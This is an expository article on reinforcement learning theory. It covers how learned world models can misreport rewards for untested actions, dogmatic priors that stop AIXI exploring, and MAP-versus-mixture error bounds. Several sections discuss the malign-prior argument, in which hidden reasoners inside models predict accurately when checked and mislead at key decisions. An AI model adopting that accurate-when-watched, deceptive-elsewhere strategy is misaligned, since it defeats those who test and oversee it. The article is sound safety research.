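# Forced exploration as a check on deceptive world models in reinforcement learning agents

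## How a world model can misreport rewards without being caught

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. At each step, the agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move its motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. The agent's history is the record of its actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action based on that history, and its value is the expected sum of future rewards under it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

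Some agents plan their actions with a world model, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far and an action. The agent follows the policy that the model predicts will earn the most. If the model is learned from experience, it has data only on actions the agent has taken, but planning also requires predictions about the others. The model can therefore be accurate about everything the agent does and badly wrong about an action it avoids. If the error makes that action look poor, the agent keeps avoiding it and never collects the data that would expose the mistake.

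One remedy is forced exploration, a rule that makes the agent take some actions its current plan does not recommend. How well it works depends on how the agent learns, and the theory is most exact for agents that learn by Bayes' rule.

### Models, weights and plans

A Bayesian agent considers many world models at once. The set of them is its model class. In the version that Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, use, the class is countable, and each model ν in it starts with a prior weight w(ν) above zero. The weights sum to 1. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights:

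w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that model ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions in h. The denominator ξ(h) is the average of that probability over all models, weighted by the prior, and ξ is called the Bayes mixture. After a history h, its next prediction is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by the posterior.

Most theorems in this field assume that the true environment belongs to the class of environments the agent considers, which Leike calls the realizable case. This assumption is weak when the class is very large, such as all computable environments, but computing with a class that large is infeasible. Cohen and colleagues concede that the same assumption makes their agent "extremely intractable".

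An agent commonly plans on such a set of weights in one of two ways. It can pick the model with the largest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, and plan as though that model were the world. BoMAI, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, does this. Or an agent can plan on the mixture, valuing each policy by the posterior-weighted average of its values under all the models. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, does this with a class that covers every computable environment.

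### Which predictions count as evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to read as a statement about odds. Take a false model ν and the true model μ. Write aₖ for the action at step k, eₖ for the observation and reward that followed, and hₖ for the history before that step. Dividing one posterior weight by the other removes the mixture from the formula and leaves

w(ν | h) / w(μ | h) = w(ν) / w(μ) × the product, over all steps k so far, of ν(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ) / μ(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ)

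Each factor in the product concerns the action the agent took at that step, so ν's predictions for other actions don't affect the result. If ν and μ agree about every action taken, each factor equals 1 and the odds between them stay equal to the prior odds, however long the agent runs. The policy's action probabilities cancel because they would multiply the numerator and denominator equally. The policy affects the odds only by determining which predictions are compared.

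Predictions about actions the agent takes are on-policy, and predictions about actions it does not take are off-policy. In the discussion under Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen told the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that a model that departs from the truth on-policy loses likelihood "in expectation", whereas "off-policy predictions don't get tested". The loss is only "in expectation" because rewards can be random, so a false model can gain on the true one by chance. On average, though, the logarithm of the false model's likelihood relative to the true model's falls at every step where their predictions differ. In a deterministic environment, one wrong prediction eliminates a model.

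Leike proves that if the true environment is in the class, the mixture's estimate of the value of any policy the agent follows converges to the true value with probability 1. The same holds for a single model chosen by minimum description length, which trades fit to the data against model length and amounts to a MAP choice under a prior that favours short models. Both results are on-policy, meaning they cover only the policy the agent follows. Leike points out that if another policy is better but the agent estimates that it is worse, the agent may never follow it and so never learn its true value.

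A deceptive world model, meaning one that predicts accurately where it is tested and misstates rewards elsewhere, can persist in that gap. The outcome depends heavily on the direction of the misstatement. An under-reporting model predicts less reward for an action than the action yields, and an over-reporting model predicts more.

### Two actions, two worlds

Suppose an agent has only two actions, A and B, and each gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent observes only the reward, and the chance of getting a 1 depends only on the action. (This is a two-armed bandit, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning problem.) The agent knows that A gives a 1 with probability 0.5. It has two models of B, one true and one deceptive, and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the deceptive one. The problem has two versions.

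| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that B pays | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Deceptive model's prediction for B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Type of error | under-reporting | over-reporting |
| Better action in truth | B | A |
| Action that looks better at the start | A | B |

Suppose the agent is greedy, so at each step it takes the action with the higher expected reward according to its MAP model, with no further exploration.

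In World 1 the MAP model is the deceptive one. It gives A an expected reward of 0.5 and B an expected reward of 0.1, so the agent takes A. Both models predict a reward from A with probability 0.5, so either outcome multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.5 and leaves them at 1,000 to 1. The same thing happens at every step, so the agent forgoes 0.4 of expected reward per step forever. Nothing it receives looks surprising, and its estimate of its own policy's value, 0.5 per step, is exactly right from the start, as Leike's theorem requires.

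In World 2 the deceptive model recommends B, and taking B exposes it. The deceptive model assigns probability 0.9 to B yielding a reward, and the true model assigns 0.1. Each reward therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the deceptive model by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. The odds start at 1,000 and fall to about 1.4 when failures outnumber rewards by three, so they still favor the deceptive model. One more failure brings them to 1,000/6,561, or about 1 to 6.6, and the agent switches to A.

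B fails nine times in ten, so the lead of failures over successes grows by an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per trial. The agent switches when that lead reaches four, which takes 4/0.8 = 5 trials on average and only the minimum of four about two times in three. The lost reward is modest, at 0.4 per trial or about 2 in total. After the switch, the agent no longer tests B, so the odds again stop changing and the deceptive model keeps about 13% of the posterior weight indefinitely. The model is refuted only in the practical sense that the agent no longer acts on it.

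Five trials is a short time if only a little reward is at stake. But suppose each trial of B also carries a 10% chance of some irreversible harm, and both models assign this harm the same probability, so it does not affect the odds between them. Four trials then carry a 34% chance of harm. Averaged over all possible sequences of outcomes, the chance of harm before the agent gives up B is about 40%. A more lopsided prior raises this chance, though slowly. At starting odds of a million to 1, failures must outnumber successes by seven to displace the deceptive model, which takes nearly nine trials on average. The chance of harm then rises to about 59%.

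Planning on the mixture may help, but only over a long horizon. In World 2 a greedy mixture agent behaves exactly like the greedy MAP agent, because the mixture's estimate for B falls below 0.5 at the same moment that the odds fall below 1. In World 1 the mixture puts B's chance of giving a reward at just over 0.1, so a greedy agent stays with A. A mixture planner that looks ahead has slightly more reason to try B. Its first trial of B loses about 0.4 in expected reward, but there is a 1 in 1,001 chance that B is the better action, which would gain it at most 0.4 for each remaining step. With fewer than about 1,000 steps left, even a perfect planner leaves B alone. With a far longer horizon, it may find a test worthwhile. A MAP planner never does, at any horizon, because its single model treats B's reward rate as already known.

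Agents miss some over-reports and correct some under-reports. If B gives a reward with probability 0.1 and a model predicts 0.4, the greedy agent never checks, but it loses nothing because A is better. If an under-report still leaves B looking better than A, the agent tries B and tests the prediction. The damaging error is the one in World 1, which ranks the best action below the agent's current choice. Christiano raised this case in the 2019 forum discussion, where he said that a bogus model might agree with the true one on-policy and assign lower rewards off-policy. He added that if the models also disagree about the actions taken during exploration, the agent will eventually test the bad one.

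### What "deceptive" implies, and where such models might come from

"Deceptive" here describes a pattern of errors. The deceptive model in World 1 consists of two numbers, 0.5 and 0.1, and has no aims. A model could acquire the same pattern from a poor prior or bad extrapolation from limited data, and the arithmetic above is the same whatever the cause. The label depends on the agent's behaviour, because if the agent tried B regularly, the same model would be merely inaccurate and would soon lose its weight.

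Some writers nevertheless expect some misreporting to be deliberate. Their argument usually starts from the Solomonoff prior, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and ignores how long the program takes to run. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu develops Christiano's argument that some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and that goal-directed reasoners evolve in some of these universes. Such reasoners could work out that somebody elsewhere uses their universe's output as a prediction. They would then have a motive to predict accurately, which keeps the program's weight high, and to mislead when a decision they care about comes up. Xu guesses that specifying a suitable universe would take 10 to 1,000 bytes, whereas the observations surrounding an important decision contain perhaps a million bytes of information. One objection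 is that a program that predicts well and then misleads must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program needs no extra code for this change, because it follows from the reasoners' own strategy.

Off-policy misreporting would suit such reasoners especially well because they would lose no weight by it. A commenter under Cole Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) observes that they could make false predictions only about actions the agent is unlikely to choose. Bounds on the number of wrong predictions do not prevent this. Another comment there adds that threats may stay credible for longer than promises. If a model predicts a large reward for an action, the agent takes the action and sees whether the reward arrives, but if it predicts a punishment, the agent avoids the action and the prediction goes untested.

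Others doubt that the reasoners could do this. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), points out that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so no reasoner inside a program can simulate anyone who uses it. People would have to use a practical substitute, which would favour fast programs, and a simulation of an entire universe is slow. One reply to that post is that manipulation needs much less than a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously, but still lists many conditions for it to hold. The simulated universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of spare computing power, and its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes. He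 guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether using MAP instead of a mixture makes an agent harder to capture. Cohen thought it does, because many programs containing reasoners can combine their weight in a mixture, while under MAP only the heaviest model affects the agent's predictions. Christiano did not see why MAP would help, since the heaviest model might well contain a reasoner. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), thinks a more general argument can be made without the Solomonoff prior. All of this rests on thought experiments and rough estimates of program length, so neither side warrants much confidence.

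An exploration rule has to deal with deceptive models whatever their origin, and it can do so only through the actions it makes the agent take. Its value as a safeguard therefore depends on which false reward predictions those actions test, how soon the evidence displaces the model that made them, and how much reward the agent loses or lasting harm it does before that happens.

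## An agent that never tests a threatened punishment: AIXI with a dogmatic prior

The greedy agents in World 1 of the two-armed example are crude planners, and they never find out that B is the better action. AIXI weighs all its models and plans perfectly, but with some priors it also never tests a false prediction that keeps it from a better policy.

AIXI gives each computable environment ν the prior weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under the resulting Bayes mixture. That expectation covers the whole future, including what the agent would learn from each action and how it would use that knowledge, so AIXI has no separate exploration rule. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although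 others may get more reward in particular environments. Nobody can run AIXI, because its choices are uncomputable.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are many to choose from. The choice matters little for pure prediction, where a different machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by at most a constant. This is because a predictor observes the next symbol whatever it guessed. AIXI observes only the consequences of its own actions, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it has no such guarantee.

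### Building the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter take rewards between 0 and 1 and scale values to the same range, so a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards. They start with any universal mixture ξ, meaning one that gives every computable environment positive weight. They also choose a small ε > 0 and any computable policy π, even a poor one such as "always take A" or "do nothing".

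They then define one more environment, ν. As long as the agent's actions match π, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. At the first action that differs from π, ν pays 0, and it pays 0 for ever after, whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

Every computable environment keeps a positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows because only their ratios affect the agent's choices. Leike and Hutter call the prior dogmatic because the threat of hell keeps the agent following π as if it were a doctrine.

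The theorem applies when the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing with π, under ξ and given the history, exceeds ε. In that case, π's next action is the only optimal action under ξ′.

The proof uses the fact that ν and ξ assign the same probability to every history produced by following π, so Bayes' rule leaves their posterior weights at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). If the agent continues with π, both components predict the same rewards, and the value is above ε. If it departs, ν predicts a value of 0 and ξ predicts at most 1, so the weighted average is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, ν has 99% of the weight and the expected value of departing is at most about 0.0099. The agent will therefore stay with any policy that it expects to yield an average reward above 0.01 per step.

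The condition depends on an estimate of π's value, which may be wrong early in the agent's life. But on-policy estimates converge to the truth, so if π's true value stays clearly above ε, the condition holds from some point on. A small enough ε also makes the condition hold for any fixed number of first steps.

Environment ν is an under-reporting model inside a mixture. For each environment in ξ, it contains an altered copy, or twin, that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π and gives reward 0 after any departure. The true environment's twin has 1/ε times its weight, or 100 to 1 when ε is 0.01. As the agent gathers data while following π, the true environment and its twin gain weight relative to the other environments at exactly the same rate. The agent can therefore become excellent at predicting its own rewards without changing the odds between the true environment and its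 twin.

A longer horizon does not make testing B worthwhile here, although it could in World 1. The predicted punishment lasts as long as any possible gain, so a longer horizon increases both.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent predicts the next bit of a sequence and earns 1 for each correct prediction. Suppose π gets every third bit right. Under a prior dogmatic about π, AIXI does the same and earns an average of 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would earn by flipping a coin. If AIXI counted only the next reward, it would succeed at this task, because it would lose nothing by departing from π before a bit that π is about to miss. In a bandit problem, a suitable dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm whose expected reward is above zero.

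The Bayes-optimal policy does approach the best possible value if the model class contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In such a process, the agent can always get from any state to any other, so there can be no inescapable hell. AIXI's class is far too broad for this result to apply.

### Whether a better prior would help

One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, and they hope such failures will guide the search for a natural universal machine. One suggestion is to admit only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, using short programs. This filter is weak. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to simulate the original one, or 7 bits when ε is 0.01. Simulating the dogmatic machine on the original one takes a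 program roughly as long as a description of the original machine, π and ε, so a threat against leaving a simple policy needs only a short program. Somebody would also still have to choose the reference machine.

Averaging over all universal machines still requires a choice of weights, and different weights can reproduce any universal prior. Young (2026) shows in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that putting a prior over universal machines and mixing their predictions therefore yields exactly the original class of universal priors. The theorem concerns sequence prediction, without actions, but it gives little reason to hope that averaging would rule out dogmatic priors for an agent.

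*From AGI to ASI* defends the universal prior as mathematically motivated and not arbitrary. That is a fair reason to prefer simple environments, but it doesn't settle which machine to use when measuring simplicity. Meulemans, Nasser, Wolczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, concede that a universal prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding. They also study Self-AIXI, a variant that plans one step ahead and predicts its later behaviour from experience. They find that, with a suitable machine and a computable environment, dogmatic beliefs keep Self-AIXI from converging even to the policy that is best by its own beliefs. This disproves an earlier conjecture that only exotic model classes would cause such a failure.

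Meulemans and colleagues show why errors about rewards are especially damaging when several agents learn together. They recount a result by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see each other's moves. Players in these games can hold false beliefs about what would follow a move nobody makes. If each player's beliefs give some weight to the truth, play still comes close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain much by changing policy alone. The result fails when agents have to learn their rewards from experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make every agent's policy look optimal and that no observation contradicts. They conclude that such agents need robust exploration.

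Every universal prior contains a milder version of the threat, even if it wasn't designed to. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the fact that a short program can check the history for some simple event and give the minimum reward forever once it occurs. Until the event happens, no data count against that program. If such programs hold weight p and the lowest reward is −L, the value of continuing after the event is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With ordinary rewards (L = 0) and p = 0.002, the bound is 0.998, which would deter only an agent already earning nearly the maximum. With L = 999, it is −1. Ebtekar and Cohen add a large negative reward to the range their agent considers possible, so that it avoids novelty, even when harmless, and they leave exploration to mentors. Their design thus uses for safety the same kind of threat that stops AIXI from exploring under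 a dogmatic prior.

A universal prior also includes models that stop producing output at some point. This is commonly interpreted as a chance of death, but *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explores treating it as ignorance about what comes next.

### Giving up exploration without a threat

A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring even when its prior contains no hell. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns weight 1/2 to "0 forever" and weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the chance that action 1 gives rewards of 1 from the first step is 1/4. The discount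 factor is 0.9, meaning each reward counts for nine tenths as much as one a step earlier, and values are again scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

At step 0, always taking action 0 has a value of 0.5. Trying action 1 once gives a value of 1 if it pays, because the agent can then keep taking it. If it doesn't pay, the agent loses the first half-point and returns to action 0, which has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of the trial is

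0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The surviving starting steps had a combined prior weight of 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so the posterior weight on "never" is now 102/103. Even if every surviving starting step paid off immediately, the value of any further trial would be at most

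(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If action 1 starts to give a reward at step 500, the agent misses half a point per step from then on. The "never" model's predictions were correct for every trial the agent made and are wrong only about the later reward for action 1, which the agent no longer checks.

By the same calculation, a failed trial at any step after 8, not just at step 100, is enough to end exploration. A more patient agent reaches this point later. With a discount factor γ, any failure after step 1/(1 − γ) − 2 is enough, which is step 98 for γ = 0.99 and step 998 for γ = 0.999. The later the failure, the smaller the chance of a late reward, while the reward given up for a trial stays the same. Leike and Hutter attribute the general problem to discounting, which leads an agent to exploit what it knows before it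 has explored enough to overcome the biases of its prior.

### The case for leaving an action untested

Stopping may well be the right decision. In the example, the agent gives up a chance of at most 1 in 103 to avoid a nearly certain loss, and someone who shared its beliefs would advise the same. Cohen and colleagues describe how one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. They prove that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal performance in every computable environment has to keep trying everything, including what may destroy it, and they therefore think AIXI's decision to stop "seems like reasonable behavior". Leike and Hutter have a similar reservation about demanding so much exploration, because the agent would have to take actions it considers very likely to be extremely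 harmful or dangerous.

A Bayes-optimal agent can still need correction, even though it is the best agent by its own prior, because that ranking depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter show this with a standard measure of machine intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score when it and the measure use the same prior. If the measure uses a different universal prior, a dogmatic AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. With a prior chosen to favor it, a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

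Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue against evaluating an agent by its own prior, because a prior that a designer installs becomes part of the agent and so needs evaluating too. They would instead use the beliefs of the designer or a third party. By that standard, the child who stayed on the ground did well, since people have good independent reasons to expect a fall, but a dogmatic AIXI does badly, because nobody has any reason to believe in its hell.

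The agent can't learn whether the threatened punishment is real from its own history of following the policy π. It has to either depart from π or get evidence from someone who already knows what would happen if it did.

Forced exploration at the start may not test the threat. A commenter under the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* objects that a bad prior can include environments that this exploration does not rule out and that cause disaster later. In the dogmatic construction, if departures lead to hell only after step 10,000, then 10,000 steps of forced exploration do not change the odds between that threat and the truth.

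## How many wrong predictions a deceptive model can survive: one best model against a weighted mixture

A dogmatic AIXI never learns that its hell is false, because it never takes an action that it believes would lead there. But a model that wrongly predicts the outcome of an action the agent does take tends to lose weight when the agent sees the outcome. This limits how often such false predictions can mislead an agent over its lifetime. The limit depends on w, the prior weight of the true model, and differs enormously between an agent that relies on its MAP model and one that relies on the Bayes mixture.

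### Counting errors when nothing is random

Suppose the class contains the true model and every model in it is deterministic, meaning that it predicts exactly one observation and reward after each action. Each model's score is its prior weight times the probability it assigned to the history. The score therefore equals the prior weight until the model makes a wrong prediction, and then it drops to zero.

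The true model never makes a wrong prediction, so its score stays at its prior weight, w. A false model can be the MAP model only if it has made no wrong predictions and its prior weight is at least w. The prior weights sum to 1 and the true model has w of that, so at most (1 − w)/w = 1/w − 1 false models can have a prior weight that large. Each can be the MAP model only until its first wrong prediction about an action the agent takes, which eliminates it. A MAP agent therefore makes at most 1/w − 1 wrong predictions, whatever actions it takes.

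An agent can instead take a vote among the surviving models, weighted by their priors, and adopt the prediction with the most weight. If that prediction is wrong, only the models that predicted the actual outcome survive, and they held at most half of the surviving weight because the wrong prediction had at least as much. The surviving weight starts at 1, at least halves with each error, and can't fall below the true model's prior weight w, because the true model always survives. The agent therefore errs at most log₂(1/w) times. With w = 1/1,001, as in the two-armed example, the limits are 1,000 errors for the MAP agent and 9 for the vote.

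The MAP agent can reach its limit. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, describe N models of equal weight in an environment that always outputs 1. The true model always predicts 1. The kth of the N − 1 false models predicts 1 for the first k − 1 steps and 0 from then on. At each of the first N − 1 steps, exactly one surviving model predicts 0. If the agent breaks ties in favour of that model, it is wrong N − 1 times in a row. The vote can be wrong only at the last of these steps, where it is tied.

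The MAP agent makes so many errors in this example because the false models fail one at a time, each while it is the most probable model. An outcome eliminates every model that predicted something else, not just the most probable one, so false models that fail together cause far fewer errors. If each false model mispredicted each step with probability one half, independently of the others, each step would eliminate about half of those remaining, and all the false models would be gone after roughly log₂(1/w) steps.

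### The general bounds

When rewards are random, one wrong prediction rarely eliminates a model, so it makes more sense to measure how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The error at each step is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the two. The total error is the expected sum of these errors over infinitely many steps. For the mixture, this total is at most ln(1/w), a result that goes back to Ray Solomonoff in 1978. Poland and Hutter prove a bound of 21/w for predicting with the MAP model, which they call minimum description length prediction. Both theorems assume only that the class is countable and contains the truth.

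The theorems are about predicting sequences, but they also apply to agents. Given a policy, the history determines each action, so every world model assigns a probability to every sequence of observations and rewards. (If the policy is random, its random choices can count as extra observations that all models predict equally well.) The total then covers the predictions about the results of the actions the agent takes.

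In the proof for the mixture, the true model has weight w, so the mixture gives every history at least w times the probability that the true model gives it. The ratio of the true model's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most 1/w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is a sum with one term per step, and the expected value of each term is at least as large as the squared error at that step, so the expected sum of the squared errors is also at most ln(1/w).

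This argument fails for a succession of MAP models. Each new leader is selected based on its own record, so the errors of earlier leaders don't count against it. The leaders' predictions also don't form a single probability distribution whose losses could add up to ln(1/w).

| Prior weight of the true model | Most wrong predictions, deterministic vote | Most wrong predictions, deterministic MAP | Squared error of the mixture, at most | Squared error of the MAP model, at most |
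|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,001 | 9 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 21,000 |
| 2^(−20) | 20 | 1 million | 13.9 | 22 million |
| 2^(−100) | 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 69 | 2.7 × 10^31 |

For w = 2^(−100), the mixture's bound is about 69 and the MAP bound is about 10^30. An agent that made a billion wrong predictions every second would take about 32 trillion years to make 10^30 of them, so the MAP bound is no limit in practice. A weight of 2^(−100) is not extreme, because a prior that halves a model's weight for every bit of its length gives that weight to a program of 12.5 bytes. For a program of 1,000 bytes, the mixture's bound is about 5,500, and the MAP bound has more than 2,400 digits.

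A bound on the total also limits how often the predictions can be badly off. With w = 2^(−100), the mixture's probability for some outcome is off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 6,900 steps on average. For errors of more than 0.01, the limit is about 690,000 steps, so even a mixture can keep making small errors for much longer than large ones.

A MAP model can also be completely certain of something false. Poland and Hutter consider a fair coin and two models of it with equal weight, one in which the coin is fair and one in which it always gives 0. Half the time the first flip is a 0, and the always-0 model then has the higher weight. It assigns no probability to a 1, although the true probability is one half, while the mixture still assigns it 1/6. If a 1 stood for an accident, an agent planning with the MAP model would ignore the risk until an accident happened.

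### When one model does nearly as well

In World 2 of the two-armed example, the MAP agent's error stays far below its bound. The deceptive model misstates B's chance of paying by 0.8, so each trial of B adds 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 to the squared error. The agent gives up B after five trials on average, so its expected total is 6.4, against a bound of 21,000. The greedy mixture agent makes the same choices, and its total is about 5.2, against a bound of 6.9. The MAP agent's total is so far below its bound because the class has only two models, too few for a long series of wrong models to mislead the agent one after another.

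*On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2004) shows that the MAP bound isn't always this loose, even when every model is just a coin with a fixed bias (a Bernoulli distribution). The true coin is fair. The false models put the chance of a 1 at 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the one before. With 2^N equally weighted models in all, the MAP model's total expected squared error is at least (2^N − 5)/84. For N = 20, that is more than 12,000, while the mixture's total is below 14.

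Every false model adds about the same amount to the total error, however close it is to the truth, because a smaller bias takes longer to detect. If a coin's probability of heads differs from 1/2 by d, telling it from a fair coin takes roughly 1/d² flips, and each of those flips adds about d² to the error.

But this example is much less worrying than the deterministic one. Poland and Hutter also prove that the expected squared error at step n shrinks roughly in proportion to log(1/w)/n. Most of the huge total comes extremely late, from errors far too small to change a decision. In their 2005 paper, they call this behaviour tolerable in practice, but they call the deterministic example, where the error stays large for about 1/w steps, critical. Their *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* draws the same contrast. The accumulated error grows only logarithmically with time in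 the coin example, which is no worse than what mixtures achieve on continuous classes, but it grows in proportion to time in the deterministic example.

For coins, they also find conditions that keep the MAP total within a constant factor of the mixture's bound. For example, the class may contain few models, or false models very close to the truth may have very small weights, so that the true model doesn't compete with many near-copies of similar weight. The second condition holds if the possible biases are finite binary fractions and a fraction with k binary digits has a weight of at most 2^(−k). In simulations of such a class, the total was at most about half the length, in bits, of the true model's description.

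These results offer little protection against deceptive models because they cover only models of a coin with a fixed bias. Such a model can't predict accurately for a million steps and then change, as a dangerous model might. Poland and Hutter (2006) also say in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that it is not obvious how to extend the proofs to predictions that depend on an input, such as an agent's action.

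In the deterministic case, the MAP agent can only follow a false model if its weight is at least w, the weight of the true model. The number of such false models, rather than 1/w, therefore limits the agent's errors. If w is 2^(−100) but only ten false models have at least that weight, the agent makes at most ten wrong predictions. The most obvious deceptive model, a copy of the true program with one false prediction added, would usually need extra code. With 10 extra bits, it would have 1/1,024 of the true model's weight, so the agent would never follow it.

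Such a model could still get ahead by luck when rewards are random, but it probably won't. A step in one of Poland and Hutter's proofs shows that if the true model has prior weight w and a false model has a smaller prior weight v, the false model's chance of ever overtaking the true one is at most v/w. For the copy with 10 extra bits, that bound is about one in a thousand. The danger for a MAP agent comes mainly from false models that are simpler than the true one, such as the short programs that simulate universes in the argument about the Solomonoff prior.

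### Deceptive models that combine their weight

The bounds are better for the mixture, but Cohen preferred a MAP model for BoMAI because the weights of deceptive models can add up in a mixture. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he bet that models containing goal-directed reasoners could take over the world if together they made up 1/10, or even 1/50, of the posterior. He noted that with a MAP model, a model has no influence unless it ranks first.

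Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and deceptive models with 1/50 (2%) of the posterior weight all predict a reward of 1 for option B and 0 for option A. The models with the other 98% predict that A's reward will be higher than B's by an average of d. The mixture ranks B above A if 0.02 is greater than 0.98d, which means d is below about 0.02. With 10% of the weight, the deceptive models can overturn a margin of up to 0.11. They can't make the agent choose something the other models rate as much worse. But an agent that writes messages or long plans may have a vast number of options that are almost equally good, and a small minority of the weight could then decide which one it picks.

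If the agent acts on their prediction, though, the outcome shows that it was false. With deterministic models, the outcome then eliminates every model that made the false prediction. If those models hold a share f of the surviving weight each time, this can happen at most ln(1/w) / −ln(1 − f) times, because the surviving weight can't fall below w. For w = 2^(−100), the limit is 657 times with a share of 1/10 and 3,430 times with a share of 1/50. Both limits are far below 10^30, but they are much larger than the 100 errors the vote can make, because a minority can influence a choice without winning a vote.

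Christiano doubted MAP because the argument that such reasoners get a share of the mixture also suggests that, for most possible laws of physics, the simplest model will contain one. He also asked whether choosing the MAP model under a universal prior isn't basically the same as drawing a model at random, since some model will happen to be slightly more compressible than the rest.

If Christiano is right, using a MAP agent instead of a mixture replaces deceptive models' constant small influence with a small chance of total control. Suppose deceptive models hold a tenth of the posterior weight, and the posterior is spread over many models of similar weight. In a mixture, the deceptive models always have a tenth of the influence. A MAP agent has roughly a one in ten chance of picking one of them, and that model then determines the agent's whole plan until an error exposes it. Cohen answered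 that he hadn't realised Christiano thought a single deceptive model could plausibly have the largest share of the weight. He attributed the disagreement to different intuitions and said he wouldn't stake anything on his own.

MAP helps when there are many deceptive models that each have less weight than the true model, and it does worst when many have more. Nobody knows which situation a realistic prior would produce. Because MAP's worst case is so much worse, the mixture looks like the better default unless there is a specific reason to expect the true model to rank near the top. An agent can also avoid choosing between MAP and the mixture by comparing its leading models and asking for help when they disagree.

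### Harm, timing and untried actions

Even a small number of errors can be too many, because the bounds count errors and ignore how much harm each one does. Poland and Hutter do derive a bound on losses for predictions with two possible outcomes. If a predictor that knows the truth would lose nothing, the MAP predictor's total expected loss is at most 42/w. But this bound assumes a loss of at most 1 per step. If one possible mistake is a million times as harmful as an ordinary one, the cap and the bound both have to be a million times higher. If each wrong prediction carries a 1% chance of irreversible harm, the 100 errors that the vote can make with w = 2^(−100) together carry a 63% chance of it.

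The bounds also don't restrict when the errors occur. Squared errors need not shrink steadily, and a model may make its first false prediction at any step. Suppose all the models in Poland and Hutter's deterministic example correctly predicted 1 for a million extra steps at the start. Their weights would not change, and a MAP agent would then make the same N − 1 errors as before. A record of correct predictions is reassuring only to the extent that false models failed along the way and the true model gained weight. After any history, the same theorems apply with the true model's current posterior weight in place of w. However, the agent can't calculate this updated bound because it doesn't know which model is true.

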